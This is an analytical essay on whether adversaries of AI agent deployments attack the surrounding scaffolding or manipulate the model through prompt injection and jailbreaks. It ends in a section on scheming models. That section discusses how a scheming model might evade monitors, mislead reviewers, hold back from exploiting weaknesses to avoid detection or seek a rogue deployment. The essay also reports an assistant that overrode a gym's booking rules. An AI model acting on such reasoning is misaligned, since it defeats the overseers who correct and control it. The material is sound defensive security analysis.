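# Why adversaries of AI deployments may target the scaffolding rather than the model's behavior

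## What surrounds a deployed model and how it can be attacked

An AI model on its own takes in text and produces text. To deploy one, a company surrounds it with ordinary software, called *scaffolding*, that passes it inputs, runs its tool calls, stores its credentials (the passwords and keys it needs for other systems) and enforces limits on what it can do. An *agent* is a model running in a loop with tools, so that it can take actions as well as write text. NIST, the US standards body, makes the same distinction in its *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), which describes an agent system as one or more generative models plus "scaffolding software" that equips them with tools.

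An attacker can break or misuse the software around a model, as people have done with other software for decades, or leave that software intact and get the model to do something its owner doesn't want. NIST asked for comment only on the risks that come from having a model inside the system, and set aside flaws that agents share with all software, such as those in login checks. That scope is reasonable for a consultation but a poor guide to what an attacker would pick, since someone who wants the data behind an agent has no reason to care which risks are new.

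### One request, start to finish

The details of how agents are deployed vary by product, but *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, a 2024 post from the AI safety research group Redwood Research, describes a layout its author considered standard. It has three separate systems: an inference server that runs the model, a scaffold server that runs the agent's loop, and an execution server that runs the agent's code.

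The request first reaches the scaffold server, which bundles it with the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) and any documents that look relevant. Someone who takes over the employee's account can ask for anything the employee could, and sometimes for more. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), guidance written with its American, British, Canadian and New Zealand counterparts, gives the example of an agent that installs security patches and can write to any file on the company's devices. A malicious insider outside the IT team asks it to apply a patch and tidy up the firewall logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its own permissions allow it.

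In many organizations the bundle then travels to the model through a *gateway*, a server that routes the organization's requests to AI models and usually holds the access keys for them. Sending all requests through one server lets the organization apply the same rate limits to every team, inspect prompts and responses, and keep a central audit trail, as Microsoft's *Deploy and Configure the AI Gateway* explains. Gateways are now a standard cloud product, and Microsoft's includes a free tier of 10,000 requests a month, according to InfoQ's *Azure AI Gateway Reaches General Availability as a Standalone Service* (2026).

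The convenience of a gateway also creates a risk, because a single gateway may hold the keys to several model providers, the keys it issues to internal users, the connection details for databases and each customer's policy settings. An attacker who controls it can run up the owner's bill, read the traffic and use the connection details to reach the databases. After investigating real intrusions, Microsoft (2026) advised companies to treat gateways as "Tier-0" stores of secrets, a label for an organization's most sensitive systems.

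On the inference server, the model turns the bundle into a reply. It can't open a file or send an email itself and can only write a request to do so, known as a tool call. An attacker who controls this server has the model's weights, the numbers that make it up. Controlling only some of the text in the bundle gives an attacker far less, but may still let them steer what the model writes next.

The model's reply, perhaps a request to open the October payment records, goes back to the scaffold server, which Redwood Research calls the natural place for safety checks. Before running the action, the scaffold can ask a monitor, such as a weaker but more trusted model, whether it looks safe. Depending on the answer, the scaffold can run the action, send it to a person for review, or discard it and choose another. This makes the scaffold a valuable target, because an attacker who controls it can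 skip the check or issue tool calls that the model never wrote. An attacker who only keeps the monitor from seeing actions mostly gains time. That may be enough, since the Australian Signals Directorate warns that agents can work faster than people can watch them, and that tools sometimes act outside the area a monitor covers.

Any code the agent writes runs on the execution server inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment meant to limit what a program or agent can reach. An attacker who takes over a well-built sandbox gets some computing power and the files for the current job. What else they get depends on where the credentials are. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* describes a first design in which the agent's code ran in the same container as its access tokens. Anyone who obtained those tokens could start new, unrestricted sessions and give them work. The engineers responded by moving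 the tokens out of the sandbox's reach. They chose this over the obvious fix of narrowing each token's powers, which they thought relied on a guess about what an increasingly capable model couldn't do with a limited token. For custom tools, a proxy now fetches the credential from a vault and makes the call, so the loop that drives the model never handles the credential.

Attackers may also target the log. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* describes one that records every model call, tool call and result so that a whole run can be reconstructed. An attacker who can write to the log can erase the evidence, and even one who can only read it gets the prompts and company data it recorded. The Australian Signals Directorate recommends giving agents no write access to logs, but acknowledges that agent logs are often so long and repetitive that useful signals are hard to find.

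Many deployments lack some of these barriers. The Redwood Research post describes its author's personal agent, which had the scaffold and its code on one laptop, so a single break-in would get both. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of the ways to attack agent systems, lists the components whose compromise undermines everything else: the weights and system prompt, the systems that run and confine tool calls, the store of secrets, and the index of the company's documents. Most of these are scaffolding, and the model's output is not on the list. The survey recommends that operators treat the model as an "untrusted code generator" and assume it may follow any malicious instruction that reaches it.

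### Exploits, manipulation and attacks that use both

An *infrastructure exploit* uses a flaw, misconfiguration or stolen credential in the scaffolding or the systems it depends on. *Model manipulation* gets a model to behave as the attacker wants through what the model reads, without breaking the software.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, describes a hypothetical system that asks a model to score CVs. A candidate manipulates the model by adding hidden text that tells it to approve the CV for interview, and the model complies. The candidate could get the same interview through an infrastructure exploit. If the recruiting firm using the system had never changed the factory password on the database that holds the scores, the candidate could log in and enter a higher score without involving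 the model.

The hidden text in the CV is a *prompt injection*, which manipulates a model through instructions concealed in content it processes, such as a web page or email. When the user manipulates the model to make it ignore its restrictions, this is usually called a *jailbreak*.

Security researchers often compare how reliably attackers can exploit the scaffolding and manipulate the model. Selvi (2024), in *Non-Deterministic Nature of Prompt Injection*, observed that a database is deterministic, while a language model is deterministic only in certain configurations. A database responds to the same malicious input the same way each time. The Australian Signals Directorate notes that an agent can act differently on identical prompts, partly because of randomness in the model and partly because its environment changes. A working exploit therefore tends to keep working until someone fixes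 the flaw, while manipulating the model works some of the time.

Flaws in ordinary software can also be easier to fix than flaws in a model. In SQL injection, an old attack, text typed into a web form ends up running as a database command. Developers can rule it out by writing queries that keep commands separate from data. David C sees no equivalent for language models, which have no separate channel for instructions and predict the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. Filters that block known phrases don't help much either, because attackers can reword an attack in endless ways.

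Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents*, explain that an agent's system prompt, the user's request and the results of tool calls all end up in one shared context, although the tool results may come from anywhere. They tested eight defenses and found none that was trustworthy, useful and fast at once. Defenses that controlled the agent's actions either needed up to three times the resources of an undefended agent or refused so early that the agent became useless for complex tasks. Text filters needed fewer resources but failed against more sophisticated attacks. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), drawing on the search company Perplexity's experience of running agents for millions of users, argue more broadly that agents upset old assumptions about the separation of code from data, who has authority to do what, and predictable execution.

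The contrast is roughly right but weaker than it sounds, because exploits fail too. *Pspray* (Lee, Kwak and colleagues, 2023) reports an average success rate of 56.1% for one class of attack on the Linux kernel (the core of the operating system), and points out that failed attempts can give the attacker away. *Aftershock* (2026) reports higher rates. Of 17 kernel exploits, 15 worked at least 80% of the time, including seven that worked every time, but the other two worked only 30% and 10% of the time. The researchers had already verified these exploits, so the rates leave out any effort that never produced a working one. Neither paper tested AI scaffolding, where some weaknesses are much simpler, such as a factory password that works every time.

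A flaw can remain exploitable after a fix exists, because a patch protects only the people who install it. A *zero-day*, a flaw unknown to the software's maker, has no patch at all. SQL injection dates from the 1990s, and according to David C it peaked around 2010 and became rare only after a decade of breaches had led to better defaults. Agent deployments also split the responsibility for repairs. An issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, distinguishes deployers, who can sandbox agents and restrict their access, from the companies that supply tools and harnesses (the part of the scaffolding that runs the loop). A flaw in one company's product can therefore remain in another company's system until someone there updates it.

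A low success rate can be enough for an attacker who manipulates the model. The usual measure is the *attack success rate*, which is either the share of attempts that work or the share of targets on which the attack works within a stated number of attempts. These two figures can differ widely. If an injection works on one attempt in ten and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. In practice, attempts are unlikely to be fully independent, and each failure can leave a trace, which is why David C suggests watching for failed tool calls.

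Many attacks belong to both categories. In Anthropic's first design, an attacker needed only an injection that made the model reveal the credentials stored beside it, and could then use those credentials without the model. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a case in the opposite order, in which an attacker first compromises a minor tool connected to a procurement agent, then uses carefully worded requests to make the agent change contracts and approve payments. In the logs, this looks like a trusted agent doing its job. Security engineers call this a *confused deputy*, meaning a component with high privileges that acts on behalf of someone with few. David C considers language models "inherently confusable", and concludes that an injection can do as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the model's tools.

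A *combined attack* works only if the model misbehaves and the scaffolding lets it, so a defender can stop the attack by preventing either one. These attacks are also hard to count by category because an over-privileged tool is a misconfiguration. One analyst could fairly classify an incident as prompt injection and another could classify it as an infrastructure attack.

### Four adversaries

Dehghantanha sorts attackers by position into outsiders, people who control content the agent reads, component suppliers, insiders, and those who have taken over a service the agent relies on. An attacker's position determines which routes they can use, but their choice among those routes depends more on their goals, their budget and the consequences of being caught.

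Criminals mostly want money. In the three intrusions that Microsoft investigated, the attackers collected credentials and used the hijacked machines, in two cases to mine cryptocurrency. Criminals' budgets vary enormously. One who works from abroad and is detected has often lost only one foothold and can try the next company. States look for secrets, lasting access or the means to disrupt something, and they can pay for zero-days and wait months to use them. Their operators seldom face arrest, but a state that is discovered loses an expensive tool and can face diplomatic trouble, so states have more reason than criminals to stay quiet.

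An insider needs little money or technical skill because they already have legitimate access to configurations, prompts or secrets. They may act out of grievance or for a bribe. But the employer knows their name, and an insider who is caught can lose their career or be prosecuted.

The fourth adversary is the model. A model is *scheming* if it covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend while appearing to cooperate. Braun, Chughtai and colleagues (2024) include hiding its true capabilities and objectives in the definition. *AI control* means safety measures designed to hold even if the model is scheming, such as the monitor that checks each tool call. A scheming model would start with an insider's access and whatever computing power and tools its owner had given it. If caught, it might be retrained or removed.

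A model can overstep a limit without scheming. In August 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) commented on a news report about an AI assistant that had altered a gym's booking system to reserve classes earlier than the rules allowed, and had removed another customer from a waiting list. Nobody had attacked the assistant, and the agency treated the case as a misaligned shortcut and did not suggest a hidden plan. This is closely related to *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score by a route the task's designers did not intend. Still, the gym's software allowed the changes, and it would presumably have allowed them from a model with worse intentions.

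### The question and the evidence

Four kinds of evidence help show whether each of these adversaries would target the scaffolding or the model's behavior, and how a defender should divide time and money between the two. Economic theory offers a cost-benefit model of the choice. The prices that exploit buyers, contests and bug bounties pay give some idea of how scarce and valuable each kind of attack is. Controlled tests measure success rates under known conditions, but the testers choose those conditions. Records of real attacks, including those from *honeypots* (decoy systems put online to record what attackers do), show what people tried, but only on systems that someone was monitoring. There is less evidence about the scheming model, and it comes mainly from incidents and experiments in which models got around their own limits, whatever their reasons.

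## Economic theory of how attackers choose a method

Economic models of hacking usually assume a criminal who wants to make money. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, put that criminal's calculation in one line:

value = (profit per victim × number of victims) − cost of finding the flaw and developing the exploit

This toy model treats the attacker's time and money as interchangeable. Most importantly, the attacker pays the development cost once, however many victims there are. That rewards attacks on software with huge numbers of users, even though such software is usually the best defended. An exploit for an application with 10 million users costs more than one for an application with 10,000, but not a thousand times more.

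Attacks stay generic for the same economic reason. A criminal who has broken into a million computers can't afford to study each one, so ransomware locks everyone's files and demands payment, even when an owner would have paid more to keep one email private. Carlini and colleagues observe that attackers could put great effort into a single target, such as a bank, or use the same attack on everyone, but could almost never do both.

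### What changes when AI lowers the cost

An exploit that costs less to develop needs fewer victims to pay for itself, so Carlini and colleagues expected attackers to move into the "long tail" of programs with few users. Flaws in these programs are easier to find, but exploiting them used to earn too little to justify the cost of finding them. Much AI scaffolding probably belongs in this long tail, since a gateway or a tool connector may have a few thousand installations and a company's in-house agent has one.

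Cheap AI can also raise the profit per victim. Carlini and colleagues tested this on half a million emails from 150 employees of Enron, the collapsed energy company. A conventional scanning tool found slightly more than 300 passwords, and almost a third of its hits were false. A language model found more than 600, and over 95% of its hits were correct. The scan cost $1.50 with the conventional tool and about $60 to $100 with the cheapest suitable models, or roughly 40 to 67 cents per employee. An attacker who has copied an agent's logs also has to find the valuable material in them, and can now afford to do so for each victim separately.

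They wrote when language models were still worse than human experts at finding and exploiting flaws, and they expected the models to give little help to the most sophisticated attackers. Costs have since fallen sharply. In *Failure got cheap*, the blogger lucavauda collected figures for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system after about 1,000 runs costing under $20,000 in total. It also built a working exploit for a Linux kernel flaw in about a day for under $2,000. lucavauda had expected cheap exploits mainly to redirect attackers towards obscure software, but came to think the bigger change was that attackers can afford many more attempts.

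Many of those attempts will fail, but Carlini and colleagues thought this mattered little, since a 10% failure rate reduces the value of an attack by only 10%. This slightly understates the attacker's loss, because failures reduce income but not the development cost. If an exploit that cost $40,000 would have brought in $100,000, losing a tenth of the income cuts the profit from $60,000 to $50,000, or by a sixth. Still, a criminal can tolerate a failure rate that would ruin a legitimate product.

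This doesn't mean that attackers should prefer exploits to manipulation. A prompt injection also takes some effort to write, attackers can reuse it, and AI reduces that effort too. But manipulation took little effort to begin with, so AI saves attackers less.

### Why many possible attacks never happen

Most internet users have obvious weak links in their security, yet come to no harm in a given year. Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, pointed out that this is hard to square with security engineers' frequent claim that a system is only as strong as its weakest link. They argued that someone who attacks everybody at once has to make a profit on average. Knowing the name of a person's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but learning the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. The mass attacker's results depend on the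 combined effort of all the defenders, so one careless user makes little difference to those results.

Herley (2014) argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* that an attack method is profitable only if its average gain, including failed attacks, exceeds its cost, including the cost of choosing victims and turning access into money. Both steps are harder than they look. If one target in 10,000 is worth attacking and one attack in 20 must pay off, the attacker has to find a visible sign that is about 500 times more common among the worthwhile targets than among the rest. To show the difficulty of turning access into money, Herley cites a network of hijacked computers that sent a third of the world's spam in 2010 but apparently earned its owners only $2.7 million.

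In AI deployments, this slightly favors attacks on the scaffolding. A gateway is easy to recognize as valuable because it is built to hold keys. Whether an agent can be manipulated into doing something lucrative depends on its tools and permissions, which an outsider often can't see. Herley's *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* makes the related point that attackers who put effort into each victim reach far fewer people and so need value that is both visible and concentrated.

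Attacks on the scaffolding and attacks on the model's behavior can each be scalable or not. Herley calls an attack scalable if its cost grows much more slowly than the number of victims. An attacker who targets scaffolding can scale an exploit for a popular gateway, but not one for a flaw in a single company's custom code. Among attacks on behavior, an injection on a web page that thousands of agents read is scalable, while a carefully researched message to one company's procurement agent is not. A profit-seeking attacker has reason to prefer scalable attacks of either kind.

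The argument is also weaker than it was in 2011. Looking up a million dogs' names was expensive because a person had to do it, and the Enron test suggests that a language model could do comparable work for well under a dollar per person. Herley regarded cost as the "principal brake" on attackers and accepted that if it fell to zero, defenders would again have to block every attack. He was also writing about two billion ordinary users, who vastly outnumber the criminals. Companies that run agents are fewer and richer, and some do face an attacker who will keep looking for the weakest link.

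### Attackers who reuse what works

An attacker who already has a working exploit has little reason to build another. Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model*, worked out how long such an attacker should wait. The old exploit earns less each month as owners patch their machines, while a new one requires a large payment up front. The best policy is to do nothing until the old exploit has decayed enough. Under their assumptions, the best time to switch is

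T* = (1/δ) × ln[C/r − (δ/(λ + δ)) × Δθ × N]

where C is the cost of the new exploit, r the revenue per compromised machine and N the number of machines. Δθ is the extra share of machines that the new exploit would open, λ is the rate at which owners patch, and δ is the rate at which the attacker discounts future income. The wait gets longer as C rises and shorter as Δθ rises. A second exploit for the same version of the same program opens no new machines, so Δθ is zero and the attacker has little reason to pay for it.

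To test this, Allodi and colleagues used the security company Symantec's records of attacks on more than a million computers, covering up to three years for each. They compared pairs of successive attacks on similar machines. In every category of software, the second attack usually exploited the same flaw as the first. A new flaw became the more likely choice only after about 800 days, and about 20% of pairs 1,000 days apart still used the same exploit. An earlier version of the work, *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), put the typical life of an exploit at two years.

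One apparent exception fits the theory rather well. Attackers used two different flaws in version 7 of Internet Explorer, though they should have had no reason to use the second. Allodi and colleagues compared the published code and found that the second exploit was a rearranged copy of the first, so it had taken almost no work to make.

The evidence is weaker for server software, the category closest to AI scaffolding. Attackers moved to a second flaw in the same server version about as often as they moved to a different version, although the theory predicts a clear difference. The simpler of the regressions by Allodi and colleagues also explains only about 10% of the variation in how many machines an attack reached. They acknowledge that other causes could produce the same pattern, such as a shortage of people who can write good exploits or criminals' difficulty in finding suppliers. They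 also collected the data in 2013, when writing a new exploit took a skilled person a long time. In their formula, as in Herley's condition, the attacker who exploits everything is the special case in which C falls to zero, and AI is pushing C toward zero.

For AI deployments, work aversion predicts that criminals will start with the tools they already have. A gang with tools for breaking into ordinary servers will use them on servers that run AI, and will learn to manipulate models only when the old tools stop being profitable. The prediction is based on habit, so it would reverse for an attacker who already relies on a collection of working jailbreaks.

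### Simple tricks against machine-learning systems

Researchers studied how to fool machine-learning models for years before anyone deployed an agent. Many of their attacks use *gradients*, which show how each small change to an input would shift the model's output, to compute a change that causes a mistake. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) argued that criminals rarely use this method. In slides for a talk on the paper, Apruzzese and colleagues (2023) wrote that a real attacker chooses the cheaper route to the goal. That route is seldom the one in the research literature.

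Their main evidence came from a commercial system that detects phishing pages (fake sites that steal passwords) from screenshots. In July 2022 it flagged 9,174 pages as uncertain. The researchers went through about 4,600 of them to find 100 that looked like deliberate attempts to fool the detector. The tricks were crude. Phishers had changed the style of the company's name on 25 pages, blurred the logo on 23 and cropped images on 20, and some had left the logo out. Phishers have used tricks like these against text-recognition software for decades.

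Researchers tend to measure an attacker's effort by counting queries to the target system, but a contest to evade phishing detectors showed how misleading this can be. The winning team needed 320 queries, the third-placed entrant 608 and the fourth-placed team 9,982. The winning team had two people and finished on day 42, partly because they were waiting to see what their rivals did. The third-placed entrant worked alone and finished on day 12, and the fourth-placed team had apparently automated most of the work. Counting labor could therefore change the ranking completely. Of 88 academic papers on attacking or defending machine learning that Apruzzese and colleagues reviewed, only three gave any cost in money.

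They also described how Facebook fights spam. A spammer has to get past checks for automation, fake or stolen accounts, and unusual activity before a content classifier matters much, and a blocked spammer usually can't tell which check failed. The model is one component of a larger system, so an attacker may do better by going around it. Apruzzese and colleagues describe research in which attackers exploited the step that prepares an image for a classifier. The classifier correctly labeled the image it received, but that image was no longer the same as the one submitted.

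The phishing evidence has a gap because the researchers looked only at pages that had left the detector uncertain. A gradient-based attack that worked perfectly would have made the detector confident that the page was harmless, so the page would never have entered the sample. Apruzzese and colleagues admit that they can't be sure how attackers chose their changes even on the pages in the sample, because an educated guess and a computed change can look alike, and only the attacker could say which it was.

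Later work mostly agrees with them, though it adds less independent support than the number of citations suggests. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed publicly documented "real-world" attacks on machine learning and found that some wouldn't have served a real attacker's goals and that academics had carried out others without malice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which is about software that detects network intrusions, cites Apruzzese for its claim that nobody has evidence of a real intruder using gradients. But *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (2024) points to evidence that phishers deliberately try to evade machine-learning detectors, relying more on their knowledge of phishing than on textbook methods.

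This evidence does not show that attackers prefer the scaffolding. The phishers who blurred logos targeted the model's behavior, but they did it with little effort and avoided difficult mathematics. The difference between attacking a model's behavior and using difficult mathematics to do so matters more with language models, because anyone who can write a persuasive sentence can try to manipulate one. Attackers who avoid gradient methods because of the effort involved therefore have the same reason to choose prompt injection whenever a few lines of text are the easiest method that works.

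### Repeated attempts

Manipulation often fails, so its value depends on how many times an attacker can try. If each attempt has a 5% chance of working and failure carries no risk, ten independent attempts give a 40% chance of at least one success, and a hundred give a 99% chance.

Usually failure carries some risk. The provider may close the account, or someone may notice a strange tool call and block the sender. Let d be the probability that a failed attempt ends the attacker's access, and S the chance of succeeding eventually. The attacker either succeeds at once, with probability p, or fails and keeps access, with probability (1 − p)(1 − d), and is then back at the start. So

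S = p + (1 − p)(1 − d)S

which rearranges to

S = p / (p + (1 − p)d)

With p = 5% and d = 10%, the attacker's chance of ever succeeding is 34.5%, even with unlimited attempts. Lowering d to 1% raises that chance to 84%.

When p and d are small, the attacker's eventual chance of success depends mostly on the ratio of d to p. If they are equal, the attacker succeeds about half the time. If p is 5% and d is 10%, making the model twice as hard to manipulate lowers that chance to about 20%, and catching failures twice as often without changing the model lowers it to about 21%. A low success rate for single attempts therefore offers little protection if nobody is watching for failures.

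The value of d depends heavily on the attacker's position. Someone who hides an injection on a public web page loses nothing if it fails and may never learn that it did, while an insider may get only one attempt.

### An invented example

In this example with invented figures, a criminal wants to attack several companies that all use the same AI agent. A successful attack on any one company is worth $20,000 to the criminal. An exploit for the scaffolding costs $40,000 to develop. The criminal can reuse it on every target at no further cost, and it works on 90% of them. Manipulating the model costs $200 per target, however many attempts it takes, and each attempt has a 5% chance of working.

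The exploit earns an average of $18,000 per target after the initial $40,000. With d = 10%, manipulation earns 34.5% of $20,000 minus $200, or about $6,700 per target. The expected total profits are as follows.

| Number of targets | Exploit | Manipulation, d = 10% | Manipulation, d = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −$22,000 | $6,700 | $16,600 |
| 3 | $14,000 | $20,100 | $49,800 |
| 4 | $32,000 | $26,800 | $66,400 |
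| 28 | $464,000 | $187,500 | $465,000 |
| 29 | $482,000 | $194,200 | $481,600 |

If a tenth of failures end the criminal's access, the exploit is more profitable from the fourth target on, but if only one in a hundred does, it is more profitable only from the twenty-ninth. If fewer than about 0.5% do, the exploit never becomes more profitable, because manipulation eventually succeeds on more than 90% of targets.

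Now suppose that AI reduces the cost of the exploit from $40,000 to $4,000. The exploit then pays better from the first target with d = 10%, and from the third with d = 1%. Making manipulation free instead would change little at d = 10%, since the exploit would still pay better from the fourth target. The criminal's problem with manipulation in this example is how often it fails, and saving $200 doesn't help with that. If AI also found more persuasive injections, p would rise and the comparison would shift back towards manipulation.

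### Where the model fails

The repeated-attempt formula assumes that attempts are independent, and they often aren't. An average success rate of 5% could mean that every attempt on every target has a 5% chance of success. It could also mean that attempts always succeed on 5% of targets and never on the rest, in which case a hundred attempts on a randomly chosen target have a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, not the 99% the formula gives. Real targets presumably lie between these extremes, so the formula tends to overstate the chance of success for an attacker who keeps repeating the same method.

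Attackers who learn from failure can do better than the formula suggests. lucavauda gives the example of the OpenAI agent that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The agent found a flaw by reading source code in one step and used it in the next. lucavauda suggests thinking of an attack as a chain of steps whose overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Two barriers that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99% if they fail independently. If one step is impossible, no number of attempts will get an attacker past it.

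The criminal in the example can also use the exploit forever, whereas real owners begin to patch a flaw once someone discovers it. Allodi and colleagues cite research showing that patching 90% of vulnerable systems can take more than six months. A criminal who attacks one company a week would reach the fourth within a month, probably in time to profit. Reaching the twenty-ninth would take more than six months, when the exploit might work on very few of the remaining targets. Manipulation also loses value when a developer releases a model that resists the old wording, but the attacker can then reword it for much less than the price of a new exploit.

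Some infrastructure attacks have almost no development cost. Trying a factory password might cost a dollar per target, including the time spent finding the login page. If the prize is $20,000, that is worth doing as long as the password works on more than one target in 20,000. The criminal no longer has to weigh an expensive exploit against cheap manipulation, because he can try the password on every target first and then manipulate the models of the companies where it failed. The toy model treats the two methods as mutually exclusive, but in practice the attacker is often only choosing which to try first.

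Using $20,000 for both routes is another simplification, because they are rarely worth the same amount. Control of a gateway may give the criminal the keys to several systems, while a manipulated agent can usually do only what its tools allow. The criminal also has to turn the access into money, which Herley considers one of the hardest parts of the business.

States fit the model worst. Carlini and colleagues left them out because states do not attack for profit and already have the resources they need. A state often wants one particular target, and for a single $20,000 target, manipulation is the better choice in the example. But if the target's secrets were worth more than about $72,000, the exploit would be better even for one use, because it works 90% of the time, compared with 34.5% for manipulation at d = 10%. Intelligence agencies may value a secret at far more than that, or not put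 a price on it at all. They also want to stay hidden, so they would count each failed attempt as a risk to the whole operation, even if it didn't end their access.

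## How the choice would differ for a scheming model

A scheming model already has an insider's access and doesn't need to manipulate itself. Manipulation would instead mean misleading whoever checks its work, such as a person who reviews its code or another model that monitors its tool calls. An infrastructure exploit means the same thing for a schemer as for any other adversary. Anthropic covered both routes in its April 2026 risk assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, which considered the risk that a model could "exploit, manipulate, or tamper with" an organization's systems or decision-making. Anthropic did not believe this model had dangerous coherent goals.

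The published arguments about schemers are based mainly on incentives, with some support from evidence about what current models can do. None of them relies on a confirmed case of a model scheming for long-term power.

### Spies and schemers

*I'm Sorry Dave* (2025), a paper on personnel security, points out that the usual definition of an insider fits an AI equally well if "person" is changed to "entity". Buck Shlegeris and Julian Stastny extended this comparison in Redwood Research's *What's worse, spies or schemers?* (2025), which compares a spy employed at an AI company with a scheming model the company uses.

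A scheming model and a human insider both have legitimate access, but people disagree about how much access a model needs. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans* (2025), Shlegeris notes that Facebook can keep users out of each other's messages with automated rules that work no matter what anyone types. Its engineers need broad access to do their work, so Facebook instead relies on colleagues to review their code and approve sensitive commands. Shlegeris expects AI engineers to need an employee's access while being as numerous as users, which would combine the hard parts of both problems. Several IT practitioners who commented on the post were unconvinced. One guessed that a company could get at least 80% of the benefit from no more than 20% of the access. Another observed that a person would quit a job that required asking for permission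 a thousand times in a row, but an AI can do it.

The choice also depends heavily on who writes the scaffolding. Redwood Research's *How much novel security-critical infrastructure do you need during the singularity?* contrasts AIs that only submit jobs to a company's computing cluster with AIs that rewrite the job scheduler and the operating system underneath. Shlegeris, also the author of this post, considers even the first arrangement dangerous. In the second, a model that might be scheming would be writing the software meant to contain it. Spies can also tamper with hardware themselves, while a model has no body and would have to persuade someone to do it.

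Shlegeris and Stastny see the biggest difference in coordination. Spies are very unlikely to make up even a tenth of a company's employees, so a randomly chosen reviewer is probably honest. But if one copy of a model is scheming, the others may well be too, so a company can't count on copies to catch each other's bad actions.

A company can watch a model much more closely than it can watch a human spy, who goes home in the evening, uses the internet unobserved and can meet a handler. The company controls most of what the model reads. It can also stage a temptation, erase the model's memory of it and try again with a slightly different one. But a model takes far more actions than an employee, so a few harmful ones are harder to find. The model may also have abilities that its developers failed to measure, whereas the limits of human ability are fairly well known.

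Catching one schemer would also have wider consequences than catching one spy. An employer who catches one spy may miss the others, and the government behind the spy can deny everything. Catching one schemer could give the developer evidence about every copy, and the developer can then experiment on the model. A commenter on Shlegeris's insider post made a similar point about a team of 100 developers. A company that fires one bad human developer loses about 1% of its team, but if one of 100 identical AI agents misbehaves, the company's response affects all 100.

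Shlegeris and Stastny thought spies were a more likely problem than scheming models. They put roughly 80% on the argument that foreign governments will try to steal the technology and roughly 25% on the argument for scheming, with a question mark next to each figure. They thought schemers would be more worrying than spies if both exist.

### Passing up opportunities

In the repeated-attempt formula, an attacker who fails loses access to one target, and a criminal can move on to another. A schemer may have much more to lose. In Redwood Research's *There are two fundamentally different constraints on schemers*, Shlegeris separates two reasons for a schemer to behave well. Training may change a model that behaves badly, perhaps along with the goals it was protecting. People also learn from what the model does and may restrict or withdraw it. He guesses that one attempted escape would be too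 little data to train the tendency away, but it would still be very strong evidence for the people deciding what to do next. A schemer that plans ahead might therefore leave an exploitable weakness alone.

This affects which weaknesses defenders should fix first. The obvious method is to rank them by the damage to expect if a schemer used each one. A proposal from AI control research subtracts what humans would gain by catching the model:

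net value of a weakness to the schemer = expected damage − value to humans of catching the model

Both terms are the schemer's estimates of changes in the probability that AI eventually takes over. If the result is negative, a competent schemer won't use the weakness, so a fix that makes the result more negative achieves nothing against the schemer. Defenders should therefore start with the weaknesses where the result is positive. They will seldom be sure which those are, so the proposal is to weight each fix by the probability that the result is positive. If that probability is one in ten, the fix gets a tenth of the weight it would otherwise have.

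On this view, simple monitoring might be enough for early schemers, which could do only limited damage and would lose better opportunities later if caught. More strangely, good news about alignment can make control more valuable. If developers find that future models will be easier to align than expected, they gain less by catching the present one. A weakness that wasn't worth using might then become worth using for the model, so developers should be willing to spend more on closing it.

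The proposal assumes that a schemer would lose a lot by being discovered, which might not be true. Redwood Research's *Handling schemers if shutdown is not an option* argues that AI companies won't necessarily stop deploying a model even with strong evidence that it is trying to escape. Continuing to deploy it could be defensible if its work greatly reduces the danger from other companies' AIs. But if a company is known to keep using models it has caught, the risk of discovery deters schemers less.

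Waiting also makes sense only if the model, or a successor that shares its goals, will still be around to benefit. A model that expects its replacement to have different goals may act early, even if it is unlikely to succeed. Researchers disagree about how similar the goals of successive models would be.

This reasoning also assumes that the model is competent. *Can the AI afford to wait*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that the first AI capable of a takeover could be below human level at many mental tasks and have flaws much like those of current models. Such an AI might attack when it should wait. The defenders could also make mistakes, because they have to estimate what the model believes about their defenses. If it thinks nobody is watching, or knows of a use for the weakness that they haven't considered, their calculation is wrong.

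The proposal is least useful against misbehavior that involves no long-term plan. Suppose an AI working as a programmer has become friendly with a company's executives and nudges them towards bad decisions, and monitoring has a 30% chance of exposing it. If that chance is enough to deter a competent schemer, raising it to 60% adds no protection against one. But if the nudging comes from a bias the model picked up in training, the risk of exposure won't deter it, and the better monitor is well worth having.

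The proposal acknowledges most of these limits, excludes wildly superintelligent AI for practical purposes and advises against ignoring the weaknesses that come out negative. Another reason to follow that advice for scaffolding is that human attackers can exploit the same weaknesses. A schemer might avoid using a gateway's factory password for fear of being caught, but a criminal abroad has no such fear and can use it. The discount is therefore most useful for weaknesses that only the model can reach.

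### Would a schemer prefer exploits?

An attacker who may get only one attempt has reason to want a method that works the first time. A good exploit usually does, while a reviewer may see through a misleading explanation and report it. Breaching the scaffolding could also remove the checks on every later action, whereas misleading a reviewer gets only one action approved. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* calls a deployment without its safety measures a *rogue deployment*.

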